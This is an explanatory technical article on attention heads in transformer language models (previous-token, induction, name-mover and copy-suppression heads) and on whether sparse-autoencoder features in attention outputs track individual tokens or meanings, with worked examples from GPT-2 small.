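# Token-copying attention heads and lexical features in attention-output sparse autoencoders

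## How attention moves information and how sparse autoencoders read it

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and some specialise in copying the identity of a token from one position to another. For example, suppose a model is given the text "The teacher wiped the blackboard and went to fetch the other black", and its vocabulary splits "blackboard" into "black" and "board". At the second "black", a copying head can read from the position of the earlier "board" and write a vector that makes "board" more likely as the next token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a layer's output into a few recognisable parts, called features. On this output, it would probably show an active feature with a label such as "'board' came next last time".

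Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a "board" feature of this kind in a small model, along with hundreds of similar features for other tokens. It is much less clear how much of the output of attention layers in general is tied to individual words in this way, and how much concerns topics and meanings instead.

### From tokens to logits

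A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

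Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, and so no attention, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It might still guess "board" after "black" because the pair is common in English, but the earlier "blackboard" would not affect the guess.

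Much of the research on copying heads uses GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists its configuration as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 64 dimensions per head, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model therefore has 144 heads, and the 12 heads in each layer have a combined 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, the same as the residual stream.

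### Inside one attention head

Call the residual-stream vector at position $j$ $x_j$. To compute what a head writes at position $i$, the destination, Elhage and colleagues go through three steps:

1. For every source position $j$ up to and including $i$, multiply by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. In GPT-2 small this takes 768 numbers down to 64.
2. Add up the value vectors, each with its attention weight: $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
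3. Multiply by the output matrix, $h_i = W_O z_i$, which takes the 64 numbers back up to 768, and add the result to the residual stream.

The vector $z_i$ in the middle matters most for what follows, because it is what Kissane and colleagues feed to their autoencoders.

To get the attention weights $A_{ij}$, the head computes a score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ for each source position, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. (GPT-2 also divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64.) Suppose that at the second "black" a head puts weight 0.9 on "board" and 0.1 on the first token of the text. Then $z = 0.9\,v_{\text{board}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{first}}$. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token matches, and the value vector there tends to be small, so this $z$ is close to a scaled copy of $v_{\text{board}}$.

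The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the information the head moves, so Elhage and colleagues split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit determines which source positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head moves from a source position and how it writes it at the destination. In a one-layer model without MLPs, each circuit becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries. An entry in the OV table gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a given token. In a copying head, attention to "board" raises the logit of "board" and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens.

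Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of the split between QK and OV circuits in their one-layer models. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the destination token, the head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

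There is a neat way to treat the two circuits separately. Run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights held fixed. Within a head, everything that remains is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition, so the head's output is linear in the source vectors:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The sum has one term per source position, so a researcher can see how much each position contributed. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so the split is exact only if that scale is also held fixed. The sum doesn't explain the attention weights, which the QK circuit determines.

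*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses the separation in an experiment. In a prompt that mentions a name twice, the researchers replaced only the value vector at the first mention, leaving the prompt itself unchanged. The heads' contribution followed the substituted name, whereas a head that only detects repetition should have kept writing toward the repeated name. This is direct evidence that the heads carry the identity present at the source.

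Attention to a token doesn't prove that the head copies that token. Beyond the first layer, $x_j$ is no longer just the embedding of the token at position $j$. Earlier heads and MLPs have added to it, and it may hold information about the previous token, a grammatical role or the subject of the paragraph. An OV circuit can move any of this information. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. They thought this was copying "in some very meaningful sense", though the heads weren't copying individual tokens.

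The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs. Joining their 12 $z$ vectors end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix gives the same result as multiplying each by its own matrix and summing. Kissane and colleagues train the autoencoder on the joined vector so that it can find a feature even when several heads write it together.

### Sparse autoencoders

The 768 numbers in that joined vector are hard to interpret one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that this results from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

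A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It has two halves, which in the notation of Bricken and colleagues are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, computes an activation strength $f_i$ for every feature; ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by that strength and adds everything up to rebuild the input. The $b$ terms are learned constants. For most layers of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues used 24,576 features, or 32 for every input dimension, and twice as many for layers 5 and 7. Working out 24,576 strengths from 768 numbers is feasible only if nearly all the strengths are zero.

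Training therefore minimises the sum of an error term and a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activation strengths, weighted by $\alpha$. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a high $\alpha$ gives fewer active features but loses more information, while a low $\alpha$ gives a better reconstruction that is harder to interpret. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of the features that remain active. Some newer designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

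No single number shows whether all this has worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for one, found nothing satisfactory and fell back on a combination of measures and manual inspection. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on an input. For fidelity, researchers often use loss recovered. They replace the layer's output with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

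$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with output set to zero} - \text{normal loss}}$$

If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with the layer's output set to zero, and 3.1 with the reconstruction in its place, the autoencoder has recovered 80% of the loss. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues report L0 values from 3 to 21 and loss recovered from 76% to 99%. So around 20 features out of tens of thousands usually account for most of what the layer contributes to prediction. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because setting a layer's output to zero does unusual damage, which makes the baseline easy to beat. They also can't be compared fairly with results for autoencoders on the residual stream, where zeroing does far more damage. Kissane and colleagues recommend recording the raw losses as well.

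Some features never or almost never activate. Kissane and colleagues count a feature as dead if it doesn't fire on any of 100,000 inputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found substantially more dead features in attention outputs than in the residual stream. With 32 features active at a time, between 85% and 94% of the features for one layer's attention output were dead, depending on the size of the dictionary (the full set of features). Estimates of what share of a dictionary's features do a particular thing can therefore change a great deal depending on whether dead features are included in the total.

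### How a feature gets its label

Training doesn't label the feature directions it produces, so researchers label a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature activates most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Kissane and colleagues had two raters inspect 30 randomly chosen live features per layer. For each feature, the raters saw the top 20 passages, a sample of weaker activations, the source positions that contributed most and the tokens whose logits the feature raises. They accepted a feature as interpretable only if the pattern was clear, for example if it held in all 20 top passages. Kissane and colleagues warn that the ratings are still subjective and that some features will be wrongly accepted and others wrongly rejected.

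A feature's label is a hypothesis, which Bricken and colleagues test for specificity (whether the supposed context is present when the feature is active) and sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the context is present). One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active, so looking only at the top passages would make the feature seem more specific than it is.

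*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes the tokens a feature responds to from the tokens it makes more likely, and it helps to check which of these a label describes. The "board" feature is active at the token "black" because of an earlier "board", and it raises the logit of "board" as the next token. A hasty label could mention only one of these three facts.

### Current token, earlier token or meaning

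A current-token feature might be active at the second "black" in the teacher's sentence because the current token is "black", and it would then be active on "black" almost anywhere. A source-token feature would be active there because of a particular token at an earlier position, in this case "board". Both are lexical features because the identity of a token explains their activation. A semantic feature responds to a meaning that different words can share. For example, a feature that encodes "this text is about a classroom" should be just as active when the passage mentions chalk and pupils but never a blackboard.

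Reading the top passages may not be enough to tell these apart, since texts that contain "blackboard" are often about classrooms, so changing the text works better. If "blackbird" replaces "blackboard", the source-token feature for "board" should switch off, while a current-token feature for "black" should stay on. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that seems to detect backtracking in a chain of reasoning because it activates on "wait". A semantic feature for backtracking should activate on a sentence about abandoning a blocked route, even without the word "wait", but not on a request to wait by an entrance.

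The boundaries between the three descriptions are somewhat blurry. A feature that covers "board", "Board" and "boards" is still essentially lexical, but it groups several tokens. Other features, such as the one Kissane and colleagues describe as "I am in a question", encode something closer to grammar and fit none of the three descriptions well.

The claim is that because many heads copy tokens, a large share of the features that autoencoders find in attention outputs are source-token features. This is plausible because a copying head that attends to one position at a time writes something close to one vector from a fixed set, with one vector per token in the vocabulary. An autoencoder trained to use few features at a time can do so by giving each common vector its own feature. It can't do this for every token, since 24,576 features are fewer than half the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.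 The same layers also contain features for topics, so the lexical share has to be measured.

The closest measurements come from other parts of the model. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK autoencoder on the layer-21 activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight model, and only 17.2% passed a test for a stable semantic or functional concept. The other 82.8% are not necessarily lexical, because the count included features without a usable explanation, and a feature could fail by having no clear pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of top-ranked candidate "reasoning" features depended heavily on particular tokens, but those features were a selected group, so the result is weak evidence about a whole dictionary. Testing the claim itself would require sampling features at random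 from an attention-output dictionary, varying words and meanings separately for each one, and counting how many fall into each category.

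## Previous-token and induction heads, 2021–2022

If attention outputs break up into token features, they do so because copying is common. The clearest evidence of this copying comes from one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of small attention-only transformers and examined the largest entries in the resulting matrices. In the one-layer models, most heads used much of their capacity to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to.

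### Copying in one-layer models

Let $W_E$ be the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. In a one-layer model, the vector at a source position is just the embedding of the token there, so a head's effect on the logits comes down to one product of matrices, the expanded OV matrix:

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Read from right to left, the product embeds the source token, turns it into a value vector, writes that vector out and converts it to logits. The result is the head's OV table. Its columns are source tokens, and its diagonal entries measure how much each token raises its own logit.

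The QK circuits of these heads attend only to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, so a head copies "board" to positions where "board" is already a reasonable guess. Sometimes a head promotes a token slightly different from the one it attends to. Many tokenizers store " Ralph", with a leading space, as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", which is still lexical behavior but not strictly copying.

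$M$ has billions of entries, too many to read through, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attention to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The group of tokens might be narrow, such as the different capitalisations of one word, or as broad as all plural words. Most eigenvectors also have negative entries, so there are often two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words, and attention to one raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. By this measure, 10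 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with Elhage and colleagues' direct inspection of the weights.

They were careful to say that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. The trouble is that eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. Here is a made-up example with a vocabulary of only "Harry" and "Potter", in that order:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

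The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but the first column shows that attention to "Harry" lowers the logit of "Harry" by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that the matrix copies on average, though not necessarily for each token. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal, and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures gave similar results, but Elhage and colleagues didn't consider any of them a fully robust definition of copying.

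Heads in slightly larger models that copy gender, plurality or tense can also pass the test without copying any particular token. A head that copies plurality, for example, has a large positive eigenvalue for "all plural words". Since such heads appeared only in the larger models, 10 of 12 is probably a fair count here, but the same test on a larger model would count both lexical and grammatical copying.

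Even a head that really copies tokens copies imprecisely. Everything it moves must fit into a small vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), and 50,000 tokens can't all have perpendicular directions in 64 dimensions, so attention to one token also changes the logits of others. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) measured this effect in a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of continuing it from the left. The expanded OV matrix of one copying head was clearly diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens, but over the whole vocabulary, only about one token in five received the highest logit when it was the source token.

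### The induction circuit, position by position

The copying heads in a one-layer model rely on statistics learned in training about which token can follow which. Elhage and colleagues found a more flexible mechanism in two-layer models, the induction head. It attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies that token, regardless of how common the pair is in English.

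If each word and the full stop in "Harry Potter sat down. Everyone knew Harry" is one token, the first "Harry" is at position 1, "Potter" is at position 2 and the final "Harry" is at position 8. The model should predict "Potter" next.

The circuit begins with a previous-token head in layer 0. At every position, this head attends to the position just before and writes the identity of the token there. Let $P$ stand for its matrix $W_O W_V$ and $e$ for the embedding of a token. Leaving out everything else in the layer, the residual stream at two of the positions is now

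$$x_2 = e_{\text{Potter}} + P\,e_{\text{Harry}}, \qquad x_8 = e_{\text{Harry}} + P\,e_{\text{knew}}$$

The added vector tags each position with the previous token, which is "Harry" at "Potter" and "knew" at the final "Harry".

In layer 1, the induction head computes a score for every position it could attend to from position 8. The part of the score that matters compares the current token with the tag at position $j$:

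$$e_{\text{Harry}}^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, P\, e_{\text{token at } j-1}$$

If the matrices in the middle give a high value when the two tokens are the same, the score is high at position 2, since the token before "Potter" was "Harry". It is low at position 1, even though the token there is "Harry", because the head compares against the tags and position 1 has no "Harry" before it. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of the keys of another. (The key is the vector $W_K x_j$ that a source position contributes to the score.)

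The OV circuit then copies the token by reading the vector at position 2 and writing a vector at position 8 that raises the logit of "Potter". The head attends to position 2 because of the tag "Harry", but it copies the token at that position, "Potter".

| Head | Reads from | Writes at | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (layer 0) | Position 1, "Harry" | Position 2, "Potter" | The token before this one was "Harry" |
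| Previous-token head (layer 0) | Position 7, "knew" | Position 8, "Harry" | The token before this one was "knew" |
| Induction head (layer 1) | Position 2, "Potter" | Position 8, "Harry" | "Potter", in a form that raises its logit |

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) sets out the complete contents of the final vector for a circuit of this shape. Apart from information about positions, it is a sum of four token embeddings. With $C$ for the $W_O W_V$ of the induction head, the sum in this example is

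$$e_{\text{Harry}} + P\,e_{\text{knew}} + C\,e_{\text{Potter}} + C P\,e_{\text{Harry}}$$

The last term is the tag from position 2, which the induction head carries along with "Potter". In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, terms that had passed through two heads in this way contributed little to the predictions. The matrices $P$ and $C$ rotate each embedding into its own subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream), so a later head can read one of the four tokens separately from the others.

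The separate subspaces are essential because if the previous-token head wrote "Harry" in the same directions as an ordinary embedding, the vector at position 2 would blend "Harry" and "Potter" with no record of which came first. But with separate subspaces, the head can carry a token's identity without making that token more likely to come next, so it may fail a copying test based on logits. A count of heads with positive eigenvalues can therefore miss some heads whose output is thoroughly lexical.

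An autoencoder trained on $z$ vectors doesn't depend on logits, so it should be able to find both kinds of output. For the previous-token head, it would have a feature that is active at "Potter" and means "the previous token is 'Harry'". For the induction head, it would have a feature that is active at the final "Harry" and means "'Potter' followed 'Harry' last time". Both are source-token features, but only the second predicts the next token.

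### Why one layer isn't enough

An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. Before any attention, the vector at position 2 contains "Potter" and the vector at position 8 contains "Harry". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the token to copy and the repeated token share no information at this stage. A head in the first layer could match the final "Harry" with the first one, but it could then copy only "Harry". To find "Potter", a head needs the vector at position 2 to include the fact that "Harry" came before it, so an earlier head has to add that information.

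Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, the key at "Potter" can include "Harry" without help from an earlier layer. If one-layer models fail to form induction heads only because this tag is missing, the change should allow them to do so. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much of it, but the modified ones did, and deeper models with the same change developed it earlier in training than usual.

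Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another way to build the circuit, a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism that depends on the model adding a vector for each position to the residual stream. At the final "Harry", an earlier head attends to the first "Harry" and copies its position, 1, instead of a token. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to position 2. In this version, only the induction head writes a token identity. Kissane and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on GPT-2 small, where some heads that help with induction may therefore not produce lexical features.

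### How well the account fits real heads

Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token after each earlier copy of the current one. If the account is right, the matrix that compares tokens with tags should also favour identical tokens and the OV matrix should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They did for all the induction heads. There is some risk of circularity, because Elhage and colleagues had originally noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But checking the eigenvalues was still a real test, because strong K-composition could just as well have come with negative ones.

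"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" was later corrected for a bug in the code behind its diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two induction heads relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit in the worked example is therefore the simplest version. Many real induction heads match on more than one preceding token, and later work on GPT-2 small distinguishes long-prefix from short-prefix induction heads.

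A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, gives some idea of how much the simple account of these heads leaves out. Redwood replaced each head's attention pattern in a two-layer model with an idealised one and measured how much this recovered of the loss increase caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact one-token matches (or else to the first token of the text) recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained. The replication also found that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens with some fuzziness between words of similar meaning. Redwood confirmed that the previous-token head writes token identities into a new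 subspace and that the induction head's QK matrix maps them back to the usual embedding.

Evidence from larger models is less clear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measured accuracy on an artificial induction task. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, it also fell to zero, but from only 1%. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads lowered it to 1.30%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to previous-token heads. The Pythia result is good evidence that induction depends on the tags these heads write, but the other two results add fairly little.

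Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested the circuit by copying it into another model. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, reset its embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer, and trained it on English again. It learned faster than a model starting from random weights. They then copied only its layer 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words of training, this model had 79% of the original's advantage over the model with random weights, compared with 37% when six random heads from the same layers replaced the circuit heads. When they re-initialised layer 0 and the six circuit heads in the original, it kept 6% of its advantage.

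Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand, using a few statistics measured on random tokens and none of the trained weights. The model with this circuit had 102% of the full original's advantage. A circuit with no knowledge of any language can therefore provide the whole head start, which fits their description of induction as matching by identity rather than meaning. The advantage shrank once ordinary models formed their own induction heads. The experiment shows that meaning isn't needed early in training, but not whether the heads of a fully trained model still handle only identities.

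### Scoring heads by what they do

MLPs make it much harder to trace what a head does from its weights, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head puts on the correct earlier tokens when a sequence of 25 random tokens is repeated four times. The copying score also uses 25 random tokens. The head's output is converted directly to logits, the mean is subtracted, and negative values are set to zero. The score is the amount by which the head raises the attended token's logit, as a share of the total for all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores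 correlate well with the eigenvalue measures.

Random tokens rule out the simpler copying heads of the one-layer model, which attend to whatever could plausibly come next. They also rule out topic as an explanation, since a random sequence has no topic. A head that scores highly on both tests must be able to carry the identity of a token, though it may still do other things on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One mostly repeats text literally, with a copying score of 0.89 and a prefix-matching score of 0.75. Another scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Given the same passage in English, French and German, it attends to the word in another language that corresponds to the next word, and generally pushes the prediction toward the right translation.

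The third head scores 0.69 on copying and 0.94 on prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues gave it lines of two words followed by a number that depends on the words' categories. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. It put about 65% of its attention on correct lines. The head matches lines by category, but it has to supply the number, which is a particular token. So attention can follow meaning while the output remains lexical, and labelling a feature from its attention pattern alone could easily put it in the wrong class. The translation head is a harder case, and researchers have since studied such behaviour directly in work on concept induction heads and in the HAPAX training study.

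### A sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly. In models with more than one layer, they appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and the loss curve showed a bump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which the passage repeats. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would be expected to copy it.

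"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence is much stronger for small models. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper describes the same kind of evidence as only suggestive for small models with MLPs. The largest models had no removal experiments and only 14 or 15 snapshots across training, so the case for them rested mainly on induction heads forming just as in-context learning sharply improved. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might form at the same time and account for some of the in-context learning.

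This uncertainty matters less for the question of lexical features, because large models clearly contain heads that pass the copying test, whatever share of in-context learning those heads explain. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. Olsson and colleagues also noticed a few heads in their larger models that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, then make that token less likely to be predicted next.

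### What happens when a model can copy directly

The algorithm needs only one previous-token head and one induction head, but ordinary models have many heads that do it. Godey and Artzi (2026) offer some evidence about why in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They point out that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a common training corpus, have appeared earlier in a 4,000-token context. They gave models a separate component for copying and checked how many induction heads still formed.

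The component works on the final vector at each position. It compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, much as an attention head does, to get a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$ for each position $\tau$. It then adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for every token in the context:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

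The model mixes the copying distribution with its usual prediction, $p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$, and learns when to make $\lambda$ large. The copying component assigns probability to "Potter" directly, whereas an induction head writes a vector that the unembedding must convert into a preference for "Potter".

Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if it put more than 0.3 of its attention, on average, on the correct token in a random sequence repeated once. At a total length of 128 tokens, their ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads. The models with the copying component had 4, and usually one of them did most of the copying. These models also copied better. With full attention, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, whereas the ordinary model got worse as the distance grew. At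 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

This suggests that ordinary models have many induction heads mostly because copying through the usual output is difficult, not because each head serves a different purpose. Most of them disappear when there is an easier route. Godey and Artzi trace the difficulty to training. The error signal starts with one number for each token in the vocabulary, 49,152 in their models, and must pass back through the much narrower unembedding. Their 135-million-parameter model lost more than 99% of the signal's size there. The copying component instead has one output for each position in the context, and it preserved up to 85% of the signal early in a text.

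Two experiments support this explanation. When Godey and Artzi stopped the component's training signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the improvement in prediction vanished. The component also didn't help at all in byte-level models, where the vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the model's width. Both experiments measured prediction quality, so they are only indirect evidence about the number of heads. The extra heads may instead fail to form simply because the component already does their job, regardless of how well the training signal travels.

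The component probably replaces only part of the circuit. To point from the final "Harry" to "Potter", it still needs some trace of the earlier "Harry" in the vector at "Potter", and attention layers have to put that trace there. The drop from about 14 heads to 4 is in heads that perform the second step, so it provides little evidence about previous-token heads.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model of this design has 24 layers of 32 heads, or 768 in all, so 13 to 15 induction heads are just under 2% of the total. That is a much smaller share than the 10 of 12 heads found by the eigenvalue test, but that test counts any head whose OV matrix copies, while the induction test also requires a particular attention pattern. We can't infer from either figure what share of an autoencoder's features will be lexical. A single induction head can copy almost any token in the vocabulary, so it could account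 for thousands of features. And when heads in several layers copy the same token, such as "Potter", to the same position, the autoencoders trained on those layers may each learn a feature for it.

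## Duplicate-token and copy-suppression heads, 2022–2023

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. GPT-2 small also has heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and heads that attend to a token in the context and lower its probability as the next token. Researchers found both while studying a narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once.

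Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one of their names, where the correct next word is the other name. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

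### From a repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen route with what it sends on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the information on that route mattered. They call this path patching. It led them to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

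1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John".
2. Also at the second "John", induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) attend to "and", the token after the first "John". They rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". What they write there steers later heads away from the first "John".
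4. At "to", name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. At "to", negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but lower its logit.

The name movers are the clearest copying heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token, just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the negative heads scored 98% and an average head 12%, so the negative heads lower a name's logit about as reliably as the name movers raise it. The test covered only names, a tiny part of the vocabulary.

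The circuit accounts for most but not all of the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output, the model kept 87% of the logit gap. But they also searched for counterexamples and found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by as much as 3.09 logits. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the model seems to depend on detecting which name is repeated.

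### The token signal and the positional signal

Wang and colleagues found that the output of the S-inhibition heads carries both a token signal ("avoid 'John'"), which is lexical, and a positional signal ("avoid the name in that place"), which isn't.

To separate them, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences. Using random names in the same places keeps the positional signal but removes the token signal. Swapping "John" and "Mary" in the opening clause keeps the repeated name but reverses the place of its first mention. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these average logit gaps in favour of the correct name:

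| Token signal | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or other name. The gap is then roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

The average error is 7% of the normal gap. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. With the right name but the wrong position, the model gives "John" the higher probability.

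The positional signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on sentences with altered positions, and the gap fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall, so the token signal must come mostly from somewhere else. The most likely source is the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend to that position and its residual stream already contains the name.

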